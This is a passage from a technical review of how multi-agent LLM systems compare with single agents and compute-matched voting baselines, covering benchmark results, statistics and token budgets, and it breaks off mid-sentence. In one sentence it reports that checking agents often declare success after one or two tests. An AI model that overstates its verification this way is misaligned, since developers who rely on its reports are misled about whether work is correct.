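- *ChatEval* uses three "experts" who speak in turn.
- *Jarvis* has a controller that divides the question into tasks and assigns them.
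- *CAMEL* and *AutoGen* are small conversations between two roles.

The table gives the results from June 2026. The last column but one counts every question equally, recalculated from the benchmark scores.

| System | Average of ten benchmarks | Points above or below the single agent | The same, counting every question equally | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 74.12% | – | – | 27,435 |
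| EvoAgent | 75.56% | +1.44 | +3.0 | 34,154 |
| LLM-Debate | 71.56% | −2.56 | −1.7 | 36,669 |
| ChatEval | 68.84% | −5.28 | −1.8 | 105,838 |
| Jarvis | 66.90% | −7.22 | −7.0 | 9,668 |
| CAMEL | 66.37% | −7.75 | −7.6 | 8,470 |
| AutoGen | 62.83% | −11.29 | −8.9 | 13,603 |

The size of these gaps depends on how the scores are averaged. The main average gives AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, the same weight as benchmarks with 400 questions. ChatEval solved one AIME problem and the single agent solved 14, and that difference accounts for 4.3 points of ChatEval's deficit. In a later revision of the paper, which uses three runs and pools the questions, EvoAgent is 3.05 points ahead of the single agent and the other teams are 1.71 to 8.76 points behind. Pooling the June results gives almost exactly the same gaps.

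EvoAgent's lead comes largely from one benchmark. It answered 100 more questions correctly than the single agent in June, and 63 of those were from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Without BBH, its pooled lead is 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. EvoAgent also makes many attempts at each question, so its gain may have little to do with teamwork.

AutoGen, CAMEL and Jarvis each used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, which doesn't fit the claim in Lin's abstract that the five losing teams offer more expensive trade-offs. These three also performed worse than the single agent, possibly in part because they did less work.

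The framework names can also be misleading. Lin's "AutoGen" is a new implementation in which one agent answers and a critic comments, for at most five rounds. The critic can't see everything the first agent's tools returned. In "CAMEL", agents converse without tools for at most three rounds, then an agent with tools writes the answer. In a separate check, the scores of rebuilt versions of four teams differed from official or published results by 3 to 7 points on average, and by up to 12.7 points on a single benchmark. The base models sometimes differed in that check, but errors of this size could change the order of several teams.

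The main single agent isn't the strongest possible one either. On four of the benchmarks, Lin also ran a plain ReAct agent with the same model and tools. It beat the main single agent by 11.5 points on MATH, 6.8 on BBH and 5.1 on HotpotQA, but lost by 6.8 on HumanEval. Across the four, plain ReAct averaged 77.2% and EvoAgent 76.5%. Choosing a different single agent could therefore have removed EvoAgent's lead, the only one any team had.

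In one ChatEval run on 371 arithmetic questions, the first expert was right 350 times, but the final output was right only 320 times. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and lost 36 correct ones. In one question, there are 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, and someone eats 2 pieces of fruit. The first and last experts to speak both answered 12, which is correct, but the final output was 10. Better answer extraction might have preserved the correct answer without any change to the discussion.

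### A workflow generated at run time

In the same project, a team of agents did much better on GAIA. Lin connected Claude Code to GPT-4.1 and had it form its own team. In the published example, a lead agent read a batch of questions, then created a planner, solver, verifier and writer and wrote their instructions for that batch. This system correctly answered 66.7% of GAIA's 165 validation questions, while the next-best system, Jarvis, answered 46.7%.

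A gap of 20 points on 165 questions is too large to be explained by chance. In the June results, Claude Code's advantage came entirely from the harder questions. It trailed Jarvis on Level 1, with 60.8% against 66.0%, but scored 69.6% on Level 2 and 69.2% on Level 3, where no other system exceeded 43.0% and 26.9%, respectively.

The Claude Code comparison is weaker evidence about workflows than the ten-benchmark test, because Claude Code ran outside BenchAgent. Lin matched the model, questions, answer format, scorer and broad types of tool, but Claude Code has its own prompts, file and command-line tools, permissions and ways of managing a long conversation. Its token count, about a sixth of Jarvis's, includes only tokens recorded in the saved logs.

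The missing baseline is Claude Code with GPT-4.1 and no subagents. If it also scored about 67%, the software around the model would explain the result, and the team of agents would have added nothing. This is plausible, since Princeton's two agent programs differed by 28 points on the same GAIA questions with the same Claude model. Lin recommends this test, along with versions with a fixed number of agents or no verifier.

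### Equal settings or best settings

Giving every framework identical settings can make a comparison unfair, because the same limit can constrain one framework more than another. With a limit of ten model calls, a single agent could write a program and revise it nine times, while a team with five roles would need half of the calls for each role to contribute once. Equal settings can also disable the feature that makes a framework worth using, as with Agno's summaries.

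Default settings show what a new user would get, but testers rarely stick to them completely. Dilmegani had a good reason to raise AutoGen's limit on rounds of tool calls, because an agent that stops after one round can't finish a task with several steps. The same reasoning would justify making every framework run dependent tools in order. The tester's choice of which defaults to fix will affect the ranking.

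Giving each framework its best settings is closer to what an experienced developer would do, but the tester may work harder on one framework or tune it on the test questions. Suppose someone tests ten configurations of one framework on 34 tasks, and every configuration has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, reporting only the best result would inflate the framework's score by about 13 points on average. That is more than MetaGPT's lead over AutoGen in the 34-task study.

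For a developer choosing a framework, testing each one at its best settings is fairer than testing the defaults, provided that each gets the same amount of tuning on separate practice tasks. The tester should hold constant whatever the user can't change, such as the model, available data, budget and required answer format. Prompts, memory and the order of tool calls can differ, because choosing them well is part of using the framework. The final test should use new tasks. Publishing the default scores as well would show how much the tuning contributed.

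Equal settings are better for testing whether a gain comes from the workflow, and they work best within one framework. For example, a developer can run a single agent and a team in AutoGen with the same tools, tool order and answer format, and change only the arrangement of agents. This avoids many of the differences in the first table, although the team may still use more computation.

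## Separating teamwork from extra computation

When five agents discuss a question for two rounds, they make ten calls to the model. If their final answer is right more often than the answer from one call, the improvement may come from the discussion or from the nine extra calls. Extra calls also help a model that works alone, because a developer can collect several independent answers and take the most common one. Giving both setups the same base model, prompts and tools doesn't remove this problem.

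### Greedy, sampled and matched baselines

A greedy baseline calls the model once and uses its answer, as with the single gpt-3.5-turbo answer in the CAMEL paper. A sampled baseline collects several independent answers and combines them by majority vote. It makes extra calls but involves no teamwork, because no call receives another's output. A budget-matched baseline gets the same amount of a stated resource as the team, such as tokens, and can use it for a vote, one long chain of reasoning or a mixture of the two.

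Voting helps when the model's most common answer is the right one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers is then right with probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.68$$

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to 32%.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Five attempts at a snake game will produce five different programs, so none can win a majority. For open-ended work, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends a baseline in which one more model call reads all the independent attempts and selects or merges them. This baseline is already a very small team. A system with several rounds of discussion should be able to beat it using the same number of tokens.

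### Which baseline can show a gain

PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, is a method for making these comparisons, published in November 2026. Researchers who follow it record six resources for both sides:

- thinking tokens, which the model generates while reasoning
- total tokens, both input and output, over all calls
- money
- time
- the number of independent samples
- uses of outside tools, such as search engines and programs that run tests

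Two systems almost never use equal amounts of all six resources. Researchers therefore choose which ones to match before they look at the results, and mark anything they didn't measure as unknown.

A baseline can be informative without exactly matching the team's resource use. To credit the team with a gain, researchers need a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource and still scored lower. To rule out a gain, they need a baseline that used no more than the team and scored at least as high. If the team beats a baseline that used less, researchers can't tell whether the gain came from teamwork or the extra resource.

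In a 2025 experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li, five agents answered each question, then read one another's answers and revised their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over 14 model-benchmark pairs.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Debate between five agents | 71.5% |
| Vote of five, without discussion | 74.7% |

Compared with one answer, the debate gained 4.5 points. But the vote used the five answers that the agents gave before they started discussing, so it was simply the debate stopped early. The gain therefore splits into two parts:

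$$\underbrace{0.715-0.670}_{+0.045}=\underbrace{(0.747-0.670)}_{\text{voting: }+0.077}+\underbrace{(0.715-0.747)}_{\text{discussion: }-0.032}$$

Collecting five answers helped, but discussing them then lowered the score by about 3 points on average. Debate beat the vote in 6 of the 14 pairs, but it also used more computation, so it is unclear whether the discussion or the extra computation produced those six gains.

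### How many samples match one debate

A vote of five is enough to rule out a gain for this debate, but crediting the debate with one would take a larger vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for its size. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, with a prompt of $p$ tokens and answers of $\ell$ tokens. One independent sample costs $p+\ell$ tokens. The debate makes $KT$ calls that each cost this much, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the previous answers of the $K-1$ others. The total is

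$$KT(p+\ell)+(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$$

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that use the same number of tokens:

$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)\,r,\qquad r=\frac{\ell}{p+\ell}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. For five agents, two rounds and $r=0.5$, the total is $10+1\times5\times4\times0.5=20$ samples. A third round raises the total to 35, or to about 53 if the agents reread everyone's messages from every earlier round. Answers vary in length, so measured token counts are better than the formula when available.

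The fair number of baseline samples also depends on which resource is matched. If the prompt and each answer are 500 tokens long, the two-round debate reads 15,000 tokens and writes 5,000. Ten samples would match its number of calls and the tokens it writes, and 20 would match its total tokens. At $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, 15 samples would match its price. Two papers could both report "matched compute" for the same debate while one gives the baseline twice as many samples.

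### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 team configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies report both a greedy and a sampled baseline, so 318 team results can be compared with both. The team beat the greedy baseline in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did no better than the sampled baseline.

The new baseline only partly explains the 53 reversals, because by the audit's estimate only 15 of the 53 gains had been large enough to distinguish from chance. Voting raised a single model's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, so a team that beats a single answer by 3 points has probably done no better than voting would.

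The rule about baselines gives these verdicts for all 516 configurations:

| Verdict | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Gain ruled out | 356 (69%) |
| Gain over a baseline with at least as much of the resource | 51 (10%) |
| Undetermined | 109 (21%) |

Each verdict covers only the resource that a study matched or reported, and does not account for the margin of error. Across the 474 comparisons with sampled or matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Teams led by more than chance would normally produce in 35 of these comparisons, and trailed by more than chance would normally produce in 171.

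These averages don't describe multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Some of the low scores also look more like the result of broken software than of bad teamwork. For example, AgentVerse, running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the same model alone scored between 40% and 86%.

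Papers that introduce a method can overstate its benefit. The multi-agent method MAS-Orchestra gained 8.9 points over the baselines in its own paper but lost 2.4 points in a later audit. The 53 reversals are more useful than the averages because in each one the team's score stays the same and only the baseline changes.

### Why a discussion can lose to a vote

It may seem that discussion should help as long as agents are better at correcting one another than at misleading one another. Simple arithmetic shows why this isn't enough. Suppose 75% of agents start with the right answer. In each round, 20% of the wrong agents switch to the right answer, and 10% of the right agents switch to a wrong one. After one round, the share with the right answer is

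$$0.75+(0.25\times0.20)-(0.75\times0.10)=0.725$$

Accuracy falls because there are three times as many right agents to mislead as wrong agents to correct. If the rates stay the same, accuracy eventually settles at $0.20/(0.20+0.10)$, or 67%. This is only a rough model, because in a real debate the rates also depend on how many other agents agree.

Discussion also makes agents repeat one another's mistakes, which weakens any final vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B hold three-round debates on 250 difficult multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

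The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The two were about level in accuracy (the 95% interval for the difference was −6.5 to +3.5 points), but the debate used 40% more tokens. Voting on the debate's first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the full debate and changed accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

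The experiment also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer a question and later model calls combine their answers. It scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens (interval −11.8 to −2.8).

### Matched tests that disagree

Three other studies matched different resources and reached different conclusions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) set equal caps on thinking tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared systems by estimated computing time. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) gave each system the same number of model calls for improving its prompts.

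| Study | Tasks | Baseline | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Questions that link several facts | One call with the whole thinking budget | Mostly level or behind |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions | Vote of ten | Debate +1.3 points, mixture-of-agents +2.7 |
| Dylan and colleagues | 134 household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | One agent with an improved prompt | +1.5 points, within the margin of error |
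| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | 250 MMLU-Pro questions | Vote with equal tokens | Debate −1.5 points, mixture-of-agents −7.2 |

**Thinking tokens.** Tran and Kiela tested five team designs with four models on two sets of questions. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and a final model call writes the answer. In the parallel-roles design, workers such as a fact extractor and a skeptic all read the full question. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

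| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent has a clear advantage at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 it leads the two best team designs by less than a point, so "outperform" in the title is a bit strong for large budgets. Teams scored higher in some cases. On MuSiQue, the harder question set, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.8% at the highest cap, while a single agent scored 42.8%, or 43.6% with a prompt that encouraged longer thinking. It is hard to tell how reliable that lead is, because the interval printed for the debate score, 46.1% to 47.7%, doesn't contain the score itself.

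Systems can use fewer thinking tokens than the caps allow. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on FRAMES, the other question set, the single agent used an average of 960 thinking tokens under the 10,000-token cap and scored 45.6%, while the debate used 2,496 and scored 44.4%. This strengthens the case against the debate, because it used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens and did no better.

The caps were unreliable for Gemini because the models could exceed the thinking budget, which Google's documentation describes as a guide. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100 tokens on FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. This was the team's largest win, but Google's interface reported 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent, so extra thinking could explain much of the difference.

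The reported counts may also be wrong. Under a 10,000-token cap, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning was about 359 tokens long. The reported count could still be right if some reasoning was hidden. Tran and Kiela compare systems by requested budget, the only quantity they could set.

The errors suggest why neither design is always better. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team solved 72 questions that the single agent missed, and the single agent solved 124 that the team missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to the answer and sometimes away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent solved, the team's reasoning contained the right answer but its final reply did not.

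The two MMLU-Pro tests are the hardest to reconcile because both use Llama 3.1 models and compare debate and mixture-of-agents with voting. In the test by Wunderlich and colleagues, the 70B model scored 64.3% with one answer, 68.7% with a vote of ten, 70.0% with debate and 71.4% with mixture-of-agents.

These leads over voting are small. If a team's failures and a vote's failures have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 2.8 points. The debate's lead is well below that, and the mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points is just below it. These are also the best scores among many settings tried on the same questions. Both team designs have two numbers to adjust and voting has only one, so the teams had more chances of a lucky result. Voting had stopped improving at about ten samples, though, while the mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest size tested,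 so a larger vote might not have closed the gap.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether computation is measured in tokens or in estimated time. A token count gives reading and writing equal weight, but hardware reads text much faster than it writes it, so estimated time is more favourable to teams, which read a lot. The mixture that performed well also had four layers of calls, compared with two in the one that performed badly. Model size seems a less likely cause, because Wunderlich and colleagues report the same general trend with the 8B model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes their result as undetermined, since the budgets were comparable but not matched question by question.

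Extra computation helped most on hard questions. On questions the 70B model usually got wrong with a single answer, using 15 to 20 times as much computation raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%, compared with a rise from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions. These averages include both voting and teams. But voting can't help much when the model usually gives the same wrong answer, so hard questions seem the best place to look for a benefit from discussion.

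Dylan and colleagues compared a single executor with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all using the same 7B model. For both setups, a program repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the versions that worked better, using the same total number of model calls. This raised the single agent's score on ALFWorld from 65.7% to 75.4%. The team reached 76.9%, completing two more of the 134 tasks than the optimized single agent.

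The number of calls was equal only during this search. On the test, the finished team made 32.2 calls per task and the finished single agent made 18.0, so "equal inference cost" in the title doesn't apply to the final scores. The result is still evidence against a large benefit from the team, because the single agent came within two tasks of it with fewer calls. A moderate benefit remains possible, since the 95% interval for the team's lead is about −4 to +7 points, based on the number of tasks that only one side solved.

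The search produced no custom prompts for the planner or critic, so both ran in their default versions, and the critic never changed the executor's action. Splitting one budget across three prompts may have hurt the team's results, but the team only tied with the single agent (73.9% each) even when it got two to three times as many calls. AutoGen's reminder agent did improve results on this benchmark, so an extra agent's value may depend mostly on whether it has anything useful to add.

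### When messages can add information

If every agent reads the same question and has no other source, their messages can't contain anything about the answer that wasn't already in the question or the model. Tran and Kiela and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi both derive versions of this from a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything a single agent can read, and $M$ is the set of messages made from it, then

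$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the full text does. But this limit assumes an ideal reader, and real models overlook things. Another round of discussion, another sample or a longer chain of reasoning may help a model use the information it already has. The theorem doesn't show which of these works best.

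Messages can add information when agents hold different facts. Suppose three agents each know one of three random whole numbers, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of the numbers reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. If the agents don't share their numbers, each agent's vote is no more accurate than a guess.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this situation with 200 made-up choices between four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one.

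| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote of 30, each with part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | – |

The debate did worse than guessing and worse than a debate in which the messages were irrelevant, even though it scored 17 points higher than a vote that used almost as many tokens. The comparison with the vote alone would have made teamwork look clearly successful. The agents mostly failed to share what they knew. They all mentioned every one of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. An agent that had named the wrong candidate switched only 4% of the time when all four of its peers named the same candidate, compared with 63% when the messages came from other questions.

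Voting was a very weak baseline here because the shared evidence misled every voter, so a team can beat a matched vote without combining its evidence successfully. Replacing the messages with irrelevant ones is a useful extra test, though here the irrelevant messages were also longer. When one agent can read all the evidence, as it could in this task, that works much better than splitting the evidence up.

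Sometimes a single agent has all the evidence but uses it badly. Tran and Kiela simulated this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the tokens masked, the single agent beat the sequential team by 23.4% to 22.1%, but with 70% masked, the team led by 23.1% to 22.0%. Replacing tokens with random ones produced a clearer reversal in the team's favor. When they added irrelevant sentences, however, the single agent stayed ahead. These results only weakly support splitting up long conversations, because such conversations usually contain too much readable text and very little random noise.

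**Outside tools.** A test runner or a search engine provides information that wasn't in the prompt. In the earlier example, suppose the agents run tests that block nine out of ten changes from right to wrong, but none from wrong to right, so the rate of harmful changes falls from 10% to 1%. Accuracy rises from 75% to 79% in one round and settles at $0.20/(0.20+0.01)$, or about 95%, over repeated rounds. But a single agent can run the same tests, as the simple retry systems on HumanEval did, so a fair comparison requires giving them to both the single agent and the multi-agent system.

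### From short questions to long tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Only 62 of the 474 comparisons with sampled or matched baselines in the PACE audit involve software engineering or web browsing, and 18 of those use only 20 tasks each. Teams trailed by 7.5 points on average on the software and terminal tasks, but so few tasks provide only weak evidence about long projects.

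On a long task, an agent has to gather evidence as it works. If several agents search different websites, each reads pages that the others haven't seen, so their messages can add information even though they all started with the same request. A single agent could read the same pages, but the pages may not fit into one conversation, and reading them one after another takes longer.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel, each with its own conversation, and return summaries. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. When asked to list all the board members of the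 information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Both systems in the comparison used the stronger model, so a better base model can't explain the gain, but extra computation could, because the team was free to use far more tokens. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

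The 80% figure is a correlation, so it can't show what a single agent would have done with the same tokens, or that teamwork itself contributes little. Extra tokens also don't always help. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple queries, according to a passage that Willison quotes. Moving to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the token budget of the older Sonnet 3.7 did.

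The separate conversations may matter because they let the team use so many tokens. A single agent can't simply read another million tokens of web pages once its conversation is full. In that case, the gain comes from extra computation but also depends on the team's structure. One way to test this would be to run several single agents independently, each on the whole task, with the same total tokens and tools as the team, and have one final call merge their reports. A majority vote would work badly for the board members, because it would drop any name that only one agent found. If the research team still did better, the way it divided the work would be a likely reason.

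This kind of research is unusually easy to divide, since each company's board can be researched separately. Anthropic warned in the same article that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel, and that teams work poorly when all the agents need the same context. Even so, one of the four teams in Vals AI's newer test of web applications showed a significant gain, at two and a half times the cost.

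Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, says that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It advises developers to divide work by the information each part needs rather than by type of work, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. MetaGPT and ChatDev divide software projects into similar roles. The guidance does recommend a separate agent to check finished work, because checking requires little knowledge of how the work was done, but it warns that such agents often declare success after one or two tests.

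## Separating the workflow from the strength of the model

Even when a workflow and its baseline use the same amount of computation, a test with one base model can't show whether the workflow helps other models. A workflow that helps GPT-3.5 may do nothing for a newer model, because the newer model doesn't make the mistakes that the extra agents caught. A workflow that helps a strong model may also fail with a weaker one that can't follow its instructions.

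### Every workflow with every model

The most direct solution is to run every workflow with every model on the same tasks. Here are some invented results for one team and two models:

| Invented scores | One agent | Team | Effect of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Stronger model | 70% | 64% | −6 points |
| Effect of the stronger model | +40 points | +22 points | |

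The main effect of the team is its average effect over the models, which is $(12-6)/2=+3$ points. The main effect of the stronger model is $(40+22)/2=+31$ points. The interaction is the amount by which the team's effect changes from one model to the other:

$$(64-70)-(42-30)=-18$$

The framework's gain here depends on the model. It raises the weak model's score by 12 points and lowers the other's by 6. The average gain of 3 points describes neither model, and it also depends on which models the researchers chose. Adding a second weak model with the same scores as the first would raise the average to 6.

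Some papers compare a team on a new model with a single agent on an old one. In this example, that comparison would show a gain of 34 points, from 30% to 64%. Changing the model first adds 40 points and introducing the team then subtracts 6, whereas introducing the team first adds 12 points and changing the model then adds 22. The team's contribution is therefore −6 or +12 points depending on the order, and readers can't work out either figure from a paper that reports only the 30% and the 64%.

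Interactions take a lot of data to measure. If each of the four scores comes from a different set of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 9 points for the team's average effect and about 19 for the interaction, so even the 18-point interaction above could be due to chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many tasks. Running all four setups on the same tasks usually reduces the margin, because the difficulty of the tasks then affects every score.

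### A grid of five workflows and nine models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger grid of this kind. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and task prompts for every workflow:

- *Single*: one agent does everything.
- *Independent*: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
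- *Centralized*: an orchestrator directs three agents and combines their work.
- *Decentralized*: three agents debate with one another.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly.

Six benchmarks and one missing model on two of them make 260 combinations. The table shows scores averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Teams, compared with the single agent |
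|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +20 to +28 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | −11 to +3 points |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −7 to +4 points |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −40 to −22 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | −8 to −1 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −7 (centralized) to +1 (independent) |

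Using a team lowered performance by a relative 0.3% on average across all benchmarks and team designs. However, centralized teams had a relative gain of 80.8% on finance, while independent teams had a relative loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft, so the type of task mattered far more than the number of agents.

Judging from the traces, the difference may come from how easily each task divides among agents. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looks up the recipe for a wall, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigns the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although every agent can already see the inventory. A question about a merger divides more naturally, with separate agents examining the news, the company's filings and the effects on its operations.

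Most of the finance gain didn't require agents to communicate. Independent teams gained 20 of the 28 points just by working in parallel and joining their outputs. This may be partly because three joined reports are more likely than one to contain the items on the scoring rubric.

Extra computation may also explain some of the gains. Kim and colleagues say they matched total iterations and tokens, but their appendix allows a single agent 10 iterations, a decentralized team 27 and a centralized team 45, not counting the orchestrator's own. Centralized teams also had about the same overall success rate as single agents but only a third as many successes per token, which implies they used about three times as many tokens. In the PACE audit, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the budgets as only approximately matched. The losses are more convincing than the gains, because the teams that did worse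 than the single agent on PlanCraft probably had more computation.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression fitted to all 260 scores, in which the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent does. If $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

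$$0.040-0.236\,P$$

This is positive for low scores and reaches zero at $P=0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

A team plausibly has less to add when one agent already does well, but the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it.

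The second number is uncertain too. It looks clearly different from zero if all 260 scores are independent (p = 0.004), but not after a correction because they come from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because a related number stays significant after that correction. But the related number shows only that systems in general score higher where a single agent scores higher, which would be true even if teams helped equally everywhere.

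They also report that the threshold was correct for 94% of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Each score comes from 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Luck alone can push such results towards the expected pattern, because a lucky run makes a single agent more likely both to score above 45% and to beat the team.

The benchmark averages fit the 45% threshold only loosely. Single agents scored well below it on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, but teams gained little there. Decentralized teams gained almost 4 points on WorkBench, where a single agent already scored 63%. In Vals AI's test of web applications, the only team with a significant gain improved on a single-agent score of 78%.

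### Predictions for new models

Kim and colleagues also use the regression to predict which workflow will do best. Its predictions were right for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random guessing. But they had fitted the regression to other results from the same benchmarks, so this tests how well it predicts missing results for benchmarks already in the data. On the same kind of held-out data, the regression explained 37% of the variation in scores, while a much simpler version based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

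They then tried it on three newer models, using only BrowseComp-Plus:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, predicted | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Single agent, actual | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Hybrid team, predicted | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Hybrid team, actual | 39% | 44% | 40% |
| Best team, actual | 48% | 50% | 48% |

The regression chose the hybrid team for all three models, but that wasn't the best choice for any of them. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 6 points lower than a single agent. The regression made the same predictions for all three models because they have the same score on the general index of ability it uses. However, the best team gained 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each Gemini model, so a single index of ability isn't enough to predict how much a team will help. A developer would do better to test a few workflows on the intended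 model and tasks than to rely on the regression.

Another experiment in the study mixed strong and weak models within a team. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. With 100 tasks, each gap could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests that, for this kind of search, a strong model is more useful as a subagent than as the orchestrator.

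### Weak models can fail at the workflow itself

E2EDev provides another grid, with results for six models on small web applications. The table shows the share of requirements met by a single plain model call and how many points each framework added or subtracted. It leaves out MetaGPT because it scored close to zero with every model.

| Base model | Plain call | GPT-Engineer (single agent) | Self-Collaboration | MapCoder | ChatDev |
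|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7% | +5.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.8% | −2.7 | −6.9 | −3.5 | −11.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 43.3% | +6.3 | −1.0 | +5.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 70B | 35.8% | +6.3 | +6.9 | +4.8 | +7.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 22.4% | +1.7 | −1.7 | −10.5 | −11.4 |
| Average | | +3.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −3.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that current frameworks "rely heavily on strong base LLMs". MapCoder and ChatDev cut the smallest model's score roughly in half, which supports this conclusion. Liu and colleagues suggest that working as a team requires extra skills from the model, such as dividing up the task, keeping to a role and following a long dialogue, and that errors in these accumulate.

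The rest of the table doesn't follow the order of the models' strength. Without a framework, Qwen 70B scored lower than GPT-4o mini, but it improved with every framework, while GPT-4o mini got worse with every one. ChatDev's effect differs by 19 points between these two models, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the scores are independent. Whether a study that used only one of them found ChatDev helpful would have depended on which model it used.

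### Splitting proofs into subgoals

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, report a grid for a harder kind of programming, in which the model must write a program and prove that it meets its specification. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, decides whether the result is correct. They compared two workflows:

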